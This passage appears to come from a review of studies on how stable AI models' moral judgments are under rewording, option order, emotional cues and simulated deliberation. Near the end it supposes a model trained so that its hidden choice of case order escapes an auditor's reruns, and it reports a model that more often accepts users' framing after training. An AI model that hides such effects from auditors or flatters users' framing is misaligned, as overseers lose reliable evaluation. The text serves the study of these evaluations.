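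A more recent study, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), found that some newer models have the same problem in a less visible form. A "yes" endorses a verdict, but it is also a particular word and often the first option listed, and each of these could influence the answer. The study separated these influences by varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one option broke a moral rule or harmed someone for the greater good.

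| Model | Total yes-no gap | Due to the word | Due to position | Preference for affirming, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended thinking | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | About −0.05 | +0.42 |

The −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the greater-good option 91 percentage points less often when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Most of the gap came from the words "yes" and "no" themselves. When Huang replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna strongly favored affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. The usual test, which compares the two forms of the yes-or-no question, had shown almost no bias in this model. A tendency to avoid the word "yes" could have canceled out its tendency to affirm.

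Extended reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap closer to zero by 0.70 and cut Luna's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Most experiments on brief human reflection have found less improvement, although they tested different effects.

The answer format seems to cause much of the bias. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify those answers. The models committed to one option 97.5 percent of the time, and their decisions agreed well with ratings they had given separately on numerical scales (a typical correlation of 0.87). A system designer can therefore avoid many of these biases by not forcing a yes or no. However, Huang never changed the text of the dilemmas, so the study doesn't show whether rewording them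 would change the models' verdicts.

### Retelling the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did change the text. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault, choosing among five verdicts.

Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts. That is about what we would expect by chance, since the models' verdicts changed 4 to 13 percent of the time even when the story stayed the same. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. These retellings also removed the forum's typical language, so the change in point of view may not account for the whole difference.

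The format of the task mattered even more. In a smaller set of cases, models gave the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time when the researchers moved the instructions or asked for an explanation before the verdict. When the researchers also included free-form advice, the verdicts matched across all three formats in only 35.7 percent of cases. These figures probably overstate the problem for typical conflicts, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of cases for each of four verdicts, including "no one at fault," where models are least stable. Human checkers also often disagreed about how to classify the free-form advice.

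Irrelevant emotional content can also change a model's verdict. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that emotional cues reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no judgments, with smaller effects in more capable models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that negative distractors made all the models it tested more likely to choose options that broke moral rules.

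It is unclear whether models are generally more sensitive than people to changes in how a case is presented. Cheung and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to yes-or-no wording, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes the broader question as unsettled. Answering it would require giving models and people the same cases with the same changes.

Much less research exists on whether judging one case changes a model's verdict on the next. In research on AI, "order" usually means the order of the answer options. Huang, for example, put every question in a new conversation, so no earlier case could influence the answer. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) also judged its scenarios in isolation and lists the effect of a sequence of dilemmas as something it did not investigate. An AI guide that led Fred through Push and then Switch would have the whole conversation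 in its context, and these studies don't show how much its own judgments would shift as the conversation went on.

### Consistency, prediction and reflection

A model can be good at one of the following tasks and bad at the others.

| Ability | How to test it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Giving consistent answers | Ask the same question in equivalent forms | Many tests, with large differences between models and formats |
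| Predicting people's answers under a given frame | Compare predictions with real answers to each wording or order | A few partial tests |
| Predicting what people would conclude after reflection | Make predictions, let people reflect, then compare | A test on nuclear power, in which the predictions failed |

The first two abilities can conflict, because a model has to reproduce people's inconsistency to predict them well. In the original disease problem, 72 percent of students chose the certain option under one wording and 22 percent under the other. A model that predicted 47 percent for both wordings would be consistent but wrong by 25 points each time.

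Some models match people's average moral judgments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur gave ratings similar to people's on 30 moral scenarios. The match weakened when small wording changes altered the meaning. For example, people considered it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, and the models could miss such distinctions.

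Those changes gave people a good reason to answer differently, so this was not a test of framing. But it suggests that a model's agreement with people on familiar cases is weak evidence that it can predict how they will respond to new wording. A direct test would ask a model how many people approve of flipping the switch when they judge it before Push and how many approve when they judge it after, then compare the predicted gap with the real one. The test would need new cases, though, because the model may have read about the trolley experiments during training.

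Testing the third ability requires people who have reflected on an issue. The closest large-scale approximation is a deliberative poll, in which a representative group answers questions, learns about an issue, discusses it and answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that such a poll aims to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly.

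*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers based AI agents on the records of real survey respondents and matched them to the poll's panel by initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read summaries of the issue and debated it in groups of six.

Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57 percent to 59 percent. Four simulated panels started between 29 and 70 percent and ended their debates between 31 and 49 percent. Predicting no change in the real panel's opinion would have been off by about 2 points, while the simulated debates were off by 10 to 29. Debate didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reflecting alone did.

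Predicting individuals may be harder still. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied three deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction. The support others expressed in the discussion strongly predicted how a participant's opinion changed, especially when that support came with good reasons. So a system that predicts Fred's views after a discussion must also predict what his companions will say, and it can influence the result by choosing those companions, just as it can by choosing the cases.

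A few days of discussing energy policy is far from ideal reflection on right and wrong. A model could also do badly on the poll because it lacks information about South Korean politics, not because it can't predict the effects of reflection. But models have had no comparable success that would justify trusting their predictions of what someone would conclude after fifty years.

### Can a consistent model hide the problem?

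De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that training can make a model's answers more consistent without making them better. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged best. In ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options reversed 14.3 percent of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6 percent afterward.

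Other measures did not improve. The model accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5 percent of posts, up from 5.2 percent. When it was given a conflict from each side's perspective, it agreed with both narrators about as often as before. Its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables, the only test with clear right answers, fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

When the untrained model was given four well-chosen examples, only 2.1 percent of its verdicts depended on the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts. This version was the most consistent by the usual measure, even though it was the most easily influenced by how users described their situation.

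An auditor who reruns the system with the cases in random orders could also miss an order effect if the model is consistent. Suppose the developers have trained the model to predict the conclusion Fred would reach if he started with Switch, whatever order it receives the cases in. Every run would give the same answer, so the auditor would find no effect of order. But the real Fred might reach the opposite conclusion if he started with Push. The developers would have chosen the order during training, and rerunning the finished system can't reveal that choice.

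A model that gives its own moral advice still needs to be consistent, but a model that predicts Fred's judgments is better judged by whether its answers vary when his do. An auditor could test this by randomly assigning people to different question orders, letting them reflect, and checking whether the model predicted the size of any remaining difference between the groups.
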